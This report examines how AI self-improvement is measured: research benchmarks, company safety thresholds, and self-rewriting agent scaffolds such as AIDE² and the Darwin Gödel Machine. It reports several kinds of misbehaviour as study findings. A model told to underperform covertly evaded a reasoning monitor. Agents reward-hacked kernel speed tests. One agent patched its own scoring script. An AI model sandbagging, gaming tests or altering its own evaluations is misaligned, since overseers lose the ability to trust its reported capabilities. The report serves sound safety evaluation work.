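# Routes to AI self-improvement that machine-learning research tests do not measure

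## What machine-learning research tests measure and what they leave out

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems in the work that makes later AI systems more capable. It ranges from a programmer at an AI company letting a model write part of the training code to a system designing, training and testing its own successor without human involvement. People in the field call it recursive self-improvement when each improved system does more of the next round of improving. They worry mostly about speed. If AI shortens the time from one generation of models to the next, new capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can test them or build safeguards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement, according to Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. OpenAI also says that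 fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today", in a blog post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

An AI system's capability depends on its training algorithms, the computing power (compute) used to train it, its training data, and what happens at run time, when the trained model works on a task. AI can do useful work on all four. A model can rewrite a training script to run in half the time. It can help design a chip or earn money to buy one. It can write practice problems for its successor and check the answers. Without further training, it can also improve its scaffold, the software (prompts, tools, memory, control code) that turns a model into an agent.

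Developers and institutes that want to know how far AI self-improvement has gone mostly rely on research task suites, which are sets of tests in which an AI agent does machine-learning engineering or research, such as speeding up training code or replicating a paper. These tests fit one route to self-improvement quite well, the one in which an agent does the work that a machine-learning researcher does on a computer. AI systems can also contribute through at least six other routes: building better scaffolds, generating training data, getting more out of existing data centres, designing better chips, acquiring more compute, and speeding up other sciences whose results feed back into AI.

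### Three public suites

RE-Bench comes from METR, a research institute that measures what AI agents can do on their own. Wijk and colleagues published it there in November 2024. It consists of seven environments, and in each the agent gets a machine with up to six H100 graphics processors, a starting solution, and a way to check its score as it goes. The agent has to do one of the following:

- speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the script produces;
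- write a fast kernel (a small program that runs directly on a graphics processor) for a computation called a prefix sum;
- repair a language model whose embeddings, the table that turns words into numbers, someone has scrambled;
- predict from small training runs the best model size and training length for a much larger run;
- build a model that fills in missing words without using division or exponentiation, on which the usual designs depend;
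- train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by reinforcement learning until it works as a question-answering chatbot;
- write the prompts and scaffold with which GPT-3.5 solves competition programming problems in the language Rust.

The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution by the task's author scores 1. For the human baseline, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They scored above 0 in 82 per cent of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24 per cent. With two hours per attempt, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and twice as high with 32 hours.

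Those agents are now two years old, and their scores are out of date. The suite's design still matters because later suites resemble it in that every environment has a score the agent can raise and a person can do a respectable job within one working day. Two of the seven environments go beyond training algorithms. The kernel task is a small case of getting more out of existing machines, and the Rust task involves building a scaffold, so research task suites do not ignore those routes altogether. But in the Rust task the agent builds the scaffold for a different, weaker model. Nobody then puts the agent into a better scaffold of its own making and runs it on the other six tasks, which is what self-improvement by this route would look like.

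*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), built at OpenAI, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a platform where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given data set. The team started with 5,673 completed competitions, reviewed 586 by hand, and sorted the final 75 by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The estimate was under two hours for 22 competitions, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15. An agent had up to 24 hours and a single A10 graphics processor. It earned a medal if its submission would have earned one on the human leaderboard; in a contest with more than a thousand teams, bronze means the top tenth. The best set-up of 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview model in a scaffold named AIDE, won medals in 16.9 per cent of competitions, and in 34.1 per cent when it had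 eight attempts at each.

A side experiment in the same paper is more relevant to the six routes than the headline result. The researchers ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds. It won medals in 8.7 per cent of competitions with AIDE, 4.4 per cent with OpenHands and 0.8 per cent with MLAB, a roughly elevenfold spread with the same weights. AIDE was built for Kaggle, and it kept prompting the model to improve its score until the 24 hours were up or it had produced 500 candidate solutions, while agents in the other two scaffolds sometimes stopped within minutes. The evaluators supplied the scaffolds, so MLE-bench shows how much a scaffold matters but not whether an agent could have written a good one.

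Extra hardware made no measurable difference to GPT-4o's results on MLE-bench. It won medals in 9.1 per cent of competitions without a graphics processor, 8.7 per cent with one and 10.2 per cent with two, all within the margin of error. The researchers found no attempt to use the second processor in the logs they read. These results are for 2024 agents and may well have changed. *FML-bench* (2025), which presents a rival suite of eight research tasks, argues that MLE-bench emphasises data pipelines, running experiments and formatting submissions, which may draw attention away from core machine-learning understanding.

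*PaperBench* (2025) tests whether an agent can replicate published research. It uses 20 papers from the highlighted presentations at ICML 2024, a large machine-learning conference, and breaks each into a rubric of small requirements, with 172 for a paper on pruning language models and 1,471 for one on choosing a small subset of training data. A typical requirement is that the agent has written code to generate a certain model's predictions on a certain test set. For OpenAI's o1 model, scores on the code-writing requirements alone were an imperfect guide to full replication scores, with a correlation of only 0.48. Replication repeats a gain that someone else has already made, so a high score is evidence of research skill but not direct evidence of new progress.

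### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure now

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September with the company's most capable broadly deployed model, reports on five tests of self-improvement. OpenAI introduced this set with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had dropped older tests because models were getting close to the top score on Monorepo-Bench, where they make requested changes to code, and because OPQA turned out to contain problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions.

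The test closest to real research uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's experiments that took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78.05 per cent, equal to 32 out of 41. OpenAI calls this a meaningful improvement over Sol but says it is still below the level that would indicate High capability, the lower of its two thresholds. Forty-one bugs is a small sample for such an important decision. Treating them as a random sample of the bugs OpenAI encounters gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about 13 percentage points in either direction.

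In KernelGen 1P, the agent writes and optimises kernels for hardware that OpenAI designed itself. OpenAI describes Astra's performance as strong. The NanoGPT test gives the agent one H100 and a script that trains a small language model, and the agent has to reach a target quality in less time. The score is the fraction of the baseline time saved, and the best human solution saves 72.38 per cent. Astra did better than Sol on this test. OpenAI adds that the task does not demonstrate an ability to design and operate pretraining runs at frontier scale. This is a large reservation, because the next model's capability comes from those runs.

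Of these tests, PostTrainBench Lite involves training data the most. The agent gets a small open-source base model, one H100, internet access and five hours, and must raise the model's score on a benchmark using any training it can devise, including training on data it makes itself. The test covers twelve combinations of model and benchmark. A result equal to the untrained base model's earns 0, and a result equal to or better than that of the reference version, which human developers had tuned to follow instructions, earns 1. An agent that made far better training data than the human developers would therefore get the same mark as one that only matched them.

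The last of the five, MLE-Bench Revised, keeps the most informative of the original Kaggle problems and replaces the rest with newer ones, for 72 in total. The agent may now submit up to three times and see its result on the hidden test data. To score the agent's answer, OpenAI ranks it among solutions generated by a set-up that uses a great deal of compute at run time. The resulting percentile compares the agent with other machine solutions, whereas the original medals compared it with people. OpenAI considers the revised version closer to saturation than the original.

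OpenAI concluded that Astra does not reach High in self-improvement. It also notes that all its scores are lower bounds, because a better scaffold, longer runs or further fine-tuning could elicit more capability. The same document reports that when OpenAI told Astra to do badly on Monorepo-Bench and hide it, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught none of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably. These results show no sign that Astra underperformed deliberately without being told to, but a low score is still weaker evidence of low capability than it was with earlier models.

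Anthropic had planned to rule out its next safety tier for AI research if a model scored below certain benchmark thresholds. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it acknowledged that the model had roughly reached those thresholds. The company still ruled out the tier, relying mainly on its staff's impressions of how the model handles long and complex tasks and on a survey of employees. So by early 2026, benchmark scores no longer decided the question at one of the leading developers. Relying on staff may have been the right call, because people who use a model daily know things that the scores leave out.

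### Thresholds about effects, evidence about tasks

Each company sets the thresholds in its own safety policy. OpenAI was revising its policy in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version, and two days later the Astra system card applied the High and Critical levels. OpenAI therefore appears to have judged Astra against the April 2025 wording.

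OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research and development, and OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this. The leading sign is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging sign is a jump of one model generation, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), sustained for several months. OpenAI must tighten its security controls when a model reaches High, and it has committed to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

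Google DeepMind set two comparable thresholds in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The first covers models that people have used to speed up AI development substantially beyond its historical rate. The second covers a model that can do all the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at about the same cost. Versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from before 2026 set a lower threshold at a model that could do everything an entry-level remote researcher at the company does, and a higher one at a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

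Nearly all of the thresholds in the three companies' safety policies concern effects, such as how much more researchers get done or how fast the next generation of models comes, but the evidence that the companies offer is about tasks. Chan and colleagues proposed MLE-bench as a measure for all three policies. Inferring the pace of AI progress from a Kaggle medal requires assuming that the tasks resemble the work, that an agent which finishes them frees up time that researchers then use well, and that no large part of the work lies outside the sample. OpenAI's original wording of its High threshold concerns what happens at the company when everybody there has the model. In its March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI instead described the threshold as equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer, which is a claim about ability that tests can address, and found that the test scores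 ruled this out.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. They find it unclear how far rising benchmark scores translate into productivity, because fitting AI into real work involves friction. They also observe that current benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and do little to test how well AI generates research ideas and decides which to pursue. They divide AI research into four stages, choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results, none of which includes designing or buying chips.

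OpenAI's usage records show how much a task score can differ from a company-wide effect. In September 2026, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation now logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June agents were still putting in less effort than people. By mid-August, the median researcher who uses coding agents consumed more than $600 of model output a day at list prices.

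OpenAI's finding that Astra falls short of High can still be right, even though three agent-workdays for each human one looks like an assistant for every researcher. An agent-workday measures effort, and three days of mediocre effort may be worth less than one day of a good engineer's work. Agents also still rarely did high-level planning. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the compute supply had grown over the same period, so the increase cannot all be attributed to agents. Neither the usage records nor the five tests measure the effect on research output relative to 2024, which is the quantity the threshold uses.

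The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes three objections to the Critical threshold. The first is that the lagging sign comes too late, because about three years' worth of progress would accumulate before anyone could declare the line crossed. This figure assumes that "several months" means about seven, since seven months at five times the normal pace makes 35 months of progress. Anthropic used a factor of two where OpenAI uses five. The objection applies only to the lagging sign, and OpenAI could act earlier if it recognised that it had a superhuman research agent. The second objection is that OpenAI certifies itself. The essay cites the system card for GPT-5.5, where self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. The Astra card fits the same pattern. The organisation SecureBio tested biology and the security lab Irregular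 tested cyber capabilities, while OpenAI ran all five self-improvement tests itself.

The remaining objection is that nobody can measure the threshold, since OpenAI has not defined what counts as a generation, how to compare one release with another, or how long "several months" is. This is the most damaging of the three objections, because one of OpenAI's own criteria for tracking a category is that evaluations can closely follow the potential for harm. The essay proposes halting development once an independent body finds that METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has passed two months. That would be far easier to check, but it would be another task score rather than a measure of AI's effect on the pace of development. The lagging sign is vague, but it has an advantage that the proposal would give up, because it covers a generation completed in four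 weeks whether AI sped it up through better code, better data or better chips.

OpenAI's framework places one route, an AI's ability to "acquire resources to maintain and scale its own operations", under autonomous replication and adaptation rather than self-improvement. Autonomous replication and adaptation is a research category, which means OpenAI studies it but sets no capability thresholds for it because it considers the threat models not yet mature.

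### The six routes against the suites

In the table below, "tested" means that an agent must produce a new gain of that kind, "partly tested" means that it encounters a small or indirect version, and "untested" means that nothing in the suite requires it. The top row is there for comparison.

| Way of improving AI | RE-Bench | MLE-bench | PaperBench | OpenAI's 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code and algorithms (for comparison) | Tested, at small scale | Partly tested: small models for set problems | Partly tested: known methods only | Tested, at small scale |
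| Better scaffolds | Partly tested: one task, for a weaker model | Untested: evaluators supply the scaffold | Untested | Untested |
| Generated training data | Partly tested: the chatbot task | Untested | Partly tested: one paper on selecting data | Partly tested: PostTrainBench Lite, with a ceiling |
| More from existing machines | Partly tested: kernel and script speed | Untested | Untested | Partly tested: kernels |
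| Better chips | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| More compute | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Faster progress in other sciences | Untested | Partly tested: some scientific data sets | Untested | Partly tested: some scientific data sets |

Some of these marks are debatable. MLE-bench includes a competition on how fast mRNA vaccines degrade, and the revised version includes one on modelling cells, so agents do work on scientific data there. But better predictions of mRNA decay may never make an AI system more capable, so a stricter reader could call that whole row untested. KernelGen 1P isn't counted under chips, although it runs on OpenAI's own hardware, because the agent can't change the chip.

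None of the six routes is marked simply "tested" in any of the four columns. The partial marks are still useful, because an agent that became very good at kernels would score higher on both RE-Bench and KernelGen, and faster kernels account for some of what a data centre can save. For chips and compute, a model could go from useless to excellent without changing any score in the four columns.

### Equivalent days of algorithmic progress

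A blank cell is worrying only if the route it represents produces large gains. Those gains are measured in percentages of training time, benchmark points, dollars or square millimetres of silicon, depending on the route. A convenient common unit for comparing them is the time that ordinary algorithmic progress would need to deliver the same gain.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose it grows by a factor r each year. After t days it has grown by r^(t/365). Setting that equal to a gain g and solving for t gives

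equivalent days = 365 × ln(g) / ln(r)

The growth rate r is uncertain, and Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) list estimates that include 3 and 10. At r = 3, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third in a year, and at r = 10 it falls to a tenth. Faster background progress makes a gain worth fewer days, so a gain of any size is worth about 2.1 times as many days at r = 3 as at r = 10.

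For example, the best human solution to OpenAI's NanoGPT test saves 72.38 per cent of the baseline training time. It therefore needs 27.62 per cent of that time, so g = 1/0.2762, or about 3.62, and the natural logarithm of g is 1.287. At r = 3, the gain equals 365 × 1.287 / 1.099, or about 427 days. At r = 10, it equals 365 × 1.287 / 2.303, or about 204 days.

The gain is real, but it was measured on a small model and a single processor, against a baseline that OpenAI chose. The same tricks may help less, or not at all, in a frontier training run. So although the formula converts the factor correctly, the result does not show that one script advanced the field by a year.

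A related mistake is to ignore the share of the work that a gain affects. If an agent makes a kernel twice as fast and the kernel takes up a tenth of the training time, total time falls by only 5 per cent. Then g is 1.053, and the gain is worth 17 days at r = 3 or 8 days at r = 10. Entering g = 2 would wrongly give 230 or 110 days. When gains multiply, their values in days add, so ten independent improvements of 1 per cent each are worth about 33 days at r = 3 or 16 days at r = 10.

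Different kinds of gain can be converted to this scale only roughly, and some hardly at all. A developer whose data centres deliver 10 per cent more compute can treat that as g = 1.1, equivalent to 32 or 15 days, if extra compute and more efficient algorithms are assumed to be interchangeable. That assumption is about right for one large training run. For a company that divides its compute between training, experiments and serving customers, it depends on where the extra 10 per cent goes. A better scaffold does not reduce training compute, so converting its gain requires an estimate of how much additional training would have raised the score by the same amount, and that estimate will often be poor. Cheaper chips save money, which becomes compute only if the company spends it on compute and the factories can deliver. The value of r also includes some double counting, because AI tools contributed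 to the algorithmic progress of recent years. The scale is good enough to distinguish a gain of three days from one of three hundred, but growth models are needed to determine whether a gain comes once or feeds into the next one.

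## Improving the scaffold: agents that rewrite their own code

A scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent that can program can also rewrite the scaffold it runs in. This requires no model training or new chips, and the new version takes effect the next time the agent starts. That makes the scaffold the easiest place to build and test a complete self-improvement loop.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports an eight-day run of such a loop, called AIDE². Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work at Weco AI, the company that makes AIDE, the scaffold that won the most medals in OpenAI's MLE-bench comparison. Google's AlphaEvolve and similar systems use language models to search for improvements to other programs, whereas AIDE² applies the same kind of search to a research agent's code.

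### One round of AIDE²

AIDE² has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task such as training a model to a target score. It edits code, runs it, reads the result and tries again until it has spent a set number of dollars, which covers both the model's tokens and the cost of running the programs. In the outer loop, another agent works on the research agent's own code. One round goes like this:

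1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far.
2. The rewritten agent works through a fixed set of tasks several times, with the same budget per task as every other version. The tasks come from three families: machine-learning engineering, optimisation problems in the style of programming contests, and improving the scaffolds of other agents.
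3. During each task the agent sees only a public score. When the money runs out it hands in one solution, and AIDE² scores that solution on private data.
4. The average private score is the version's grade. If it beats the best grade so far, the new version becomes the one to edit next. If not, the old version keeps its place.

About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score, which the agent could see. A loop that relied on that score instead of the private one would have accepted them as improvements.

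The model weights never changed during the run. Every version of the research agent used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the outer agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, so any gain has to come from the scaffold.

The outer agent's scaffold never changed either, even though the paper has "recursive" in its title. Weco's production agent, which the company's engineers had developed over two years, did all the rewriting during the eight days. Each accepted version became the next one for it to edit. In this field, the improver is the part of a self-improving system that proposes the changes. The main run improved a product with a fixed improver. Srikanth and colleagues used one of the new agents as the improver only in a smaller follow-up experiment.

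### Results against four criteria

Srikanth and colleagues designed the experiment around four criteria. The run should produce several improvements, since a single one might be luck. Every version should have the same evaluation budget, so that gains reflect a better method rather than a larger budget. The gains should carry over to tasks that were not used to choose the rewrites. The comparison should include a strong agent built by people.

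The run tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, past the production agent's 0.749. Two more runs of the same protocol accepted two and four rewrites.

Even if every proposed rewrite were useless, the loop would accept some by chance. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate how many in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. Suppose that none of the 99 proposals is better than the starting agent and that the grades differ only by independent random noise. The nth grade is then the highest so far with probability 1/n, so the loop accepts 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2, useless rewrites on average. The standard deviation is about 1.9, so accepting seven would not be unusual, and accepting two or four would be even less so. The timing is somewhat better evidence of real improvement, because record grades that arise by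 chance tend to come early. After step 10, the loop would accept about 2.2 more useless rewrites on average, and AIDE² accepted five. Real grades don't satisfy the assumption of independent noise exactly, so this is only a rough check.

The results on unseen tasks are much stronger evidence. Srikanth and colleagues tested four agents on four outside benchmarks. ALE-Bench contains long optimisation problems from programming contests and is scored as a contest rating. For MLE-bench, they used a recommended subset of 22 competitions and reported the average percentile. FML-bench, which now has 18 tasks, measures average improvement over the starting code. The WeatherBench 2 task is to improve the core of a physics-based weather forecasting program, a kind of problem that had not appeared in the run.

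| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0% ± 0.9 |
| Best after 47 steps | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7% ± 1.2 |
| Best after 85 steps | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9% ± 1.1 |
| Weco's production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

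The margins are one standard error. Both evolved agents beat the stripped-down starting agent on all four benchmarks, which is unlikely to be noise. The comparison with the human-built production agent is less clear. The final agent "matches or exceeds" it, as the paper claims, but the FML-bench difference is far inside the error and the MLE-bench difference is about one combined standard error. WeatherBench 2 is a single task with three runs per agent. Both evolved agents found the same family of changes to the program in every run, while the production agent found a comparable solution at most once. The only decisive win is on ALE-Bench, but the production agent did no better than the starting agent on that benchmark, so it was not a strong baseline there.

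The eight days of machine work also depended on the two years of human work, so the result does not show that one replaced the other. The starting agent inherited AIDE's human-designed search method, and the improver was itself the product of those two years.

When the budget is capped in dollars, part of the gain comes from shorter prompts, which leave money for more attempts. The starting agent pasted the full history of its attempts into its prompts, so they grew throughout a run. The final agent reads a short summary instead, and by the end of a run its prompts were 7 times smaller on MLE-bench and about 50 times smaller on ALE-Bench and FML-bench. This saving still counts as research efficiency. It doesn't explain the whole gain, because on FML-bench, where the cap was 100 steps rather than a sum of money, the final agent still did about a third better than the starting one.

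The other large change was to the search. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent uses five styles of solution, including a conservative one and an aggressive rewrite, and mostly chooses between them with a bandit algorithm, a standard method for balancing promising options against little-tried ones. Every five steps it takes the best solution so far and continues it in a different style. If at least 15 per cent of its attempts crash, it adds the most common error messages to its prompts. An experienced engineer would recognise all of these techniques. One new rule, meant to avoid picking a solution that scored well by luck, never changed which solution the agent submitted. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which components produce the gains.

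One accepted change altered the evaluation. A scoring script for one of the selection tasks failed on every test case if any one case failed, and the new agent included a patch that fixed this. The repair was legitimate and can't have affected the outside benchmarks. But it may account for some of the rise in the grade, and an agent that can repair its own scoring could presumably also damage it.

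Srikanth and colleagues therefore checked for reward hacking, or raising a measured score without achieving what the score stands for. They had the agents write graphics-processor kernels against an isolated speed test, then put the kernels into real training runs of three kinds of model. A kernel counted as a hack if it was more than 2 per cent faster in the speed test and either crashed in training or lost over half of that gain. The rate fell from 55 per cent for the starting agent to 32 per cent for the final one, compared with 39 per cent for the production agent. The sample was 38 combinations of kernel and training run, so the final agent produced three fewer hacks than the production agent. The definition also counts legitimate kernels whose gains don't carry over to training. The loop selected only for high grades, so it is mildly reassuring that this kind of failure still became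 rarer.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The best-known earlier demonstration is *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which an agent changes its own code and a coding benchmark tests whether the change helped. The name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* replaces the proof with a test because such proofs are not feasible for real software.

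The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent that has tools for running commands and editing files. In each round it picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The archive lets the system return to an old branch, whereas AIDE² always edits the current best version. The ancestry of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent includes two steps at which performance fell.

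Eighty rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about two weeks and raised the score on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, from 20 to 50 per cent. The score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents gave themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

The Polyglot experiment also shows how much selection can inflate a result. On the 50 tasks that the system used to choose between agents, the score rose 24 points, from 14 to 38 per cent. On the full benchmark, which includes those tasks, it rose 16.5 points. The SWE-bench figure also comes from tasks used for selection, so it is probably somewhat too high.

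Gains on one benchmark carried over to the other, but unevenly. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, up from 20.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was in one respect more recursive than the main run of AIDE², because its agents edited their own code. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and that version's gains tapered off quickly. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed in both versions. The argument for self-editing is that changing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving agents. This assumption is plausible, but later work gives some reason to doubt it.

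*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descent is. Its developers had found that an agent's own benchmark score can diverge from how well its descendants do. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a problem instead of between rounds. Hyperagents, like the earlier Gödel Agent, makes the modification procedure itself editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

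Scaffolds now score very high on the tasks used to evolve them, but much of the gain disappears on other tasks. Chen and colleagues collect several cases. The Mendel Gödel Machine went from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on its 60 Polyglot tasks, but the resulting scaffold added only 10 and 13.3 points on two SWE-bench variants that it had not evolved on. A comparison scaffold from the Huxley-Gödel Machine lost 3.4 points on one of those variants. In a study of a method named RRSI, the version without safeguards against overfitting had the highest score on the evolution tasks, 92.8, but scored within a point of the unevolved scaffold on unfamiliar tasks. The gains from AIDE² carried over well to new tasks.

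### Why a single test with a fixed scaffold can mislead

The scaffold comparison on MLE-bench showed that a benchmark score depends on both the model and the scaffold. Evaluators usually publish a score from one scaffold, tested around the time of the model's release, and readers then treat it as a property of the model. But the scaffold can change within a few weeks, even though the weights stay the same.

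Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used to evolve the scaffold, in both their original scaffold and the evolved one. It solved 19 per cent of 200 SWE-bench tasks in the first and 59.5 per cent in the second. OpenAI's o3-mini went from 23 to 33 per cent. An evaluator who had tested both models only in the original scaffold would have ranked o3-mini higher, although Claude did much better in the evolved one. The original scaffold was deliberately bare, so a competent evaluator would have come closer to the higher figures, but no evaluator can test a model in a scaffold that nobody has written yet.

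Srikanth and colleagues found something similar with much newer models. At a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 on ALE-Bench in the evolved scaffold, while Claude Fable 5, a far more expensive model, scored 1796 in the old one. Some of the old scaffold's weakness came from a defect. At this budget, 48 of its runs ended early because the prompt had grown longer than the model can read at once. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have mistaken this defect for a limit of the model.

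On MLE-bench, which is closer to what developers use to assess self-improvement, the new scaffold made much less difference, and with Claude Fable 5 the change was within one standard error. Strong models may need less help from a scaffold, or the benchmark may leave them little room to improve. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, and this experiment can't distinguish between them. A developer who reran only MLE-bench would have seen little of the improvement measured on ALE-Bench.

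Evaluators could fairly easily measure the benefit of a better scaffold by rerunning a research suite with it. Measuring an agent's ability to write that scaffold would take a different test, and RE-Bench's Rust task comes closest.

Researchers knew before these loops existed that a model can improve a great deal after training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as tool use, better prompts, agent scaffolds and ways of choosing among several answers. It compared them by their compute-equivalent gain, which is the estimated number of times the original training compute that a model would need to reach the same score without the technique. Most of the techniques had gains above 5 and some above 20, while the extra training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original run.

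Their clearest figure for a scaffold comes from LATS, an agent design that searches through a tree of possible solutions. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with simple prompting on a set of programming problems. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train, so the scaffold improved performance by more than a tenfold increase in training compute did. It used about 80 times as much compute at run time.

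On the common scale, a fivefold gain equals about 535 days of progress if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, or 255 days if it grows tenfold every year. A tenfold gain equals about 765 days at the slower rate and 365 at the faster one.

These figures almost certainly overestimate what a new scaffold would add today. The main reason is that they measure the gain from enhancing a plain model, which every large developer did long ago. The gain over the current best scaffold may be much smaller. Each figure also applies to only one benchmark, whereas extra training compute usually improves a model far more broadly. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high value can simply mean that more training barely helps on the chosen benchmark, and that the ratio is meaningless when a scaffold lets a model do something no plain model can do, such as running code. They would prefer to compare one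 agent scaffold with another. They also suspect that the combined gain from several techniques is less than the product of their individual gains.

In AIDE², the new scaffold improved performance on ALE-Bench more than switching from Gemini 3 Flash to Claude Fable 5 did, but converting that gain into days would require the training compute of both models, which Srikanth and colleagues don't report.

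Davidson and colleagues drew two conclusions that hold up well. Evaluators should test for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound, as OpenAI does with its scores for Astra. A developer can allow for the gap with a safety buffer, by introducing protective measures at a capability level below the dangerous one. The right size for the buffer depends on how fast scaffolds improve, and especially on whether the improvement speeds itself up.

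### The swap test

A loop can keep producing better agents without getting better at improving them, just as an engineer can spend a month tuning an engine without becoming a better engineer. Takeoff through this route would require the loop to get better at making improvements, which a rising benchmark curve alone can't establish.

Chen and colleagues explain why with an example. Two agents, A and B, both score zero, but A is hard to improve and B has one obvious fault. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one appears better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. Improvers can also appear to get worse while they are getting better, because gains shrink as an agent approaches the top of a benchmark. In an ordinary run the agent and its improver change together, so the record contains each improver only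 with the agent it was paired with, and more runs of the same kind don't solve the problem.

The remedy is the swap test, which gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, then compares what each produces on tasks that neither used for selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine study made a related but weaker comparison between an improver that could change and a frozen one. Letting the improver change was useful over a whole run, but the two versions soon had different agents to work on, so the comparison doesn't show that a late improver would beat an early one from the same start.

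Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test, which they call an "ignition test". All six runs started from the best agent after 47 steps and lasted 50 steps. That agent served as the improver in three runs, and the human-built production agent did in the other three. The average final grade was 0.780 with the evolved improver and 0.782 with the production agent. Runs with the evolved improver got close to their final level after about 20 steps, against about 40 with the production agent. The researchers call the result inconclusive because there were only three runs on each side, and they say a decisive test would cost too much. If the tie in final grades is real, an agent from the loop can do the improver's job about as well as the human-built one. That would save engineering work, but it gives no sign of acceleration.

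Chen and colleagues searched for papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, and found 114 with a working loop and an experiment. Of these, 90 describe their own system as recursive self-improvement. Among those 90, 60 per cent evaluate on tasks that were not used for any selection, and 22 per cent report at least two complete reruns of the loop with a proper evaluation of each. Srikanth and colleagues completed three runs but give outside benchmark results only for the run that accepted seven rewrites, so it is hard to say how a typical run would turn out.

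The audit found 26 studies that claim a better improver. Of these, 23 report some related comparison, nearly always with a favourable result. Only 4 compare an earlier and a later improver from the same start with equal budgets. Another 3 use the same start but don't state that the budgets were equal, and 7 compare a changing improver with a frozen one. The other 9 test something else, such as freezing the evaluator or using a rival method.

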